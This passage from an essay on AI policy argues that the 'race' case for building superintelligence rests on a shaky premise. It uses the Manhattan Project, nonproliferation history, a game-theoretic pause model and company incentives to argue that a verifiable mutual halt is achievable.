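For the race argument to work, its first premise must be that if we hold back, a particular rival will build superintelligence at about the same time and more dangerously. The weaker claim that someone will eventually build it may well be true, but it gives nobody a reason to hurry. One reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* doubts the stronger claim about China. They think the race is mostly an American framing, and that Chinese policy documents focus on spreading cheap models and putting AI into industry. Alibaba's announcement of a large investment shows that at least one Chinese company has other ambitions, but it doesn't show that China has a national program to pursue them.

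Countries have misjudged their rivals in a race before, and kept going even as the mistake became clear. Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to start the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no serious bomb program. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

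People often argue that AI is inevitable because nobody could enforce a ban. Attempts to restrict other dangerous technologies have had mixed results. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Most countries later agreed to a treaty against their spread, and more than half a century after that, only nine countries have them. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly ran an enormous program to develop them. Forbidden AI training may be easier to detect than a biological weapons program, at least while training takes thousands of scarce chips.

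Even an imperfect ban could defeat the race argument. If secret projects took ten years longer than open ones, "they will build it anyway" would no longer be a reason to build it now. People who want to win the race also tend to rely on some of the same powers that a ban would need. Amodei, for example, wants to maintain the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. A ban would need similar controls, along with inspections that China accepts.

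The premise can also become true because people believe it. In the middle column of the table, where *C* is 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause, and race otherwise. If both states put the chance at 40%, both will race and each will see its pessimism confirmed, although both would have preferred a joint pause. If they come to think a catastrophe would be twice as bad, with *C* at 6, a 13% chance is enough to make pausing the better choice, so information about the danger can partly substitute for trust.

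Zarkesh thinks something similar happens between companies. Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier partly by distrusting its competitors, so it has an incentive to keep distrusting them. The more charitably its staff judge OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own work. Zarkesh thinks rivals could find it easier to agree on a shared limit now that OpenAI has decided to publish figures for how well its models predict text, which companies had guarded closely. The letter adds that OpenAI may also expect a limit based on these figures to suit it.

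A self-fulfilling belief can still be reasonable. A depositor who hears that everyone else is withdrawing money from a bank may have to withdraw hers, even if the bank was sound until the rumor began. But the leaders of a government or a large AI company have more influence than a single depositor, because others watch what they do and adjust their own plans. They can't treat the race as beyond their control when their own choices are a large part of it. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable to build.

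Anyone who sincerely builds AI only because rivals would build it anyway must prefer that everyone stop, and so has strong reason to help bring that about. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says he isn't sure what is right for a developer who thinks it can build more safely than its competitors, but he is sure that it has an even greater responsibility to do everything it can to "change the circumstances". Such a developer could publicly offer to stop if its rivals do, and help design inspections that would let each side check that the others have stopped. The offer wouldn't make it fall behind in the race, because it would have to stop only when its rivals stopped too.

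Amodei would not make the offer in that form, because two of his reasons for rejecting a halt, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply if every rival stopped. If either reason is weak, the behavior of rivals can't strengthen it.
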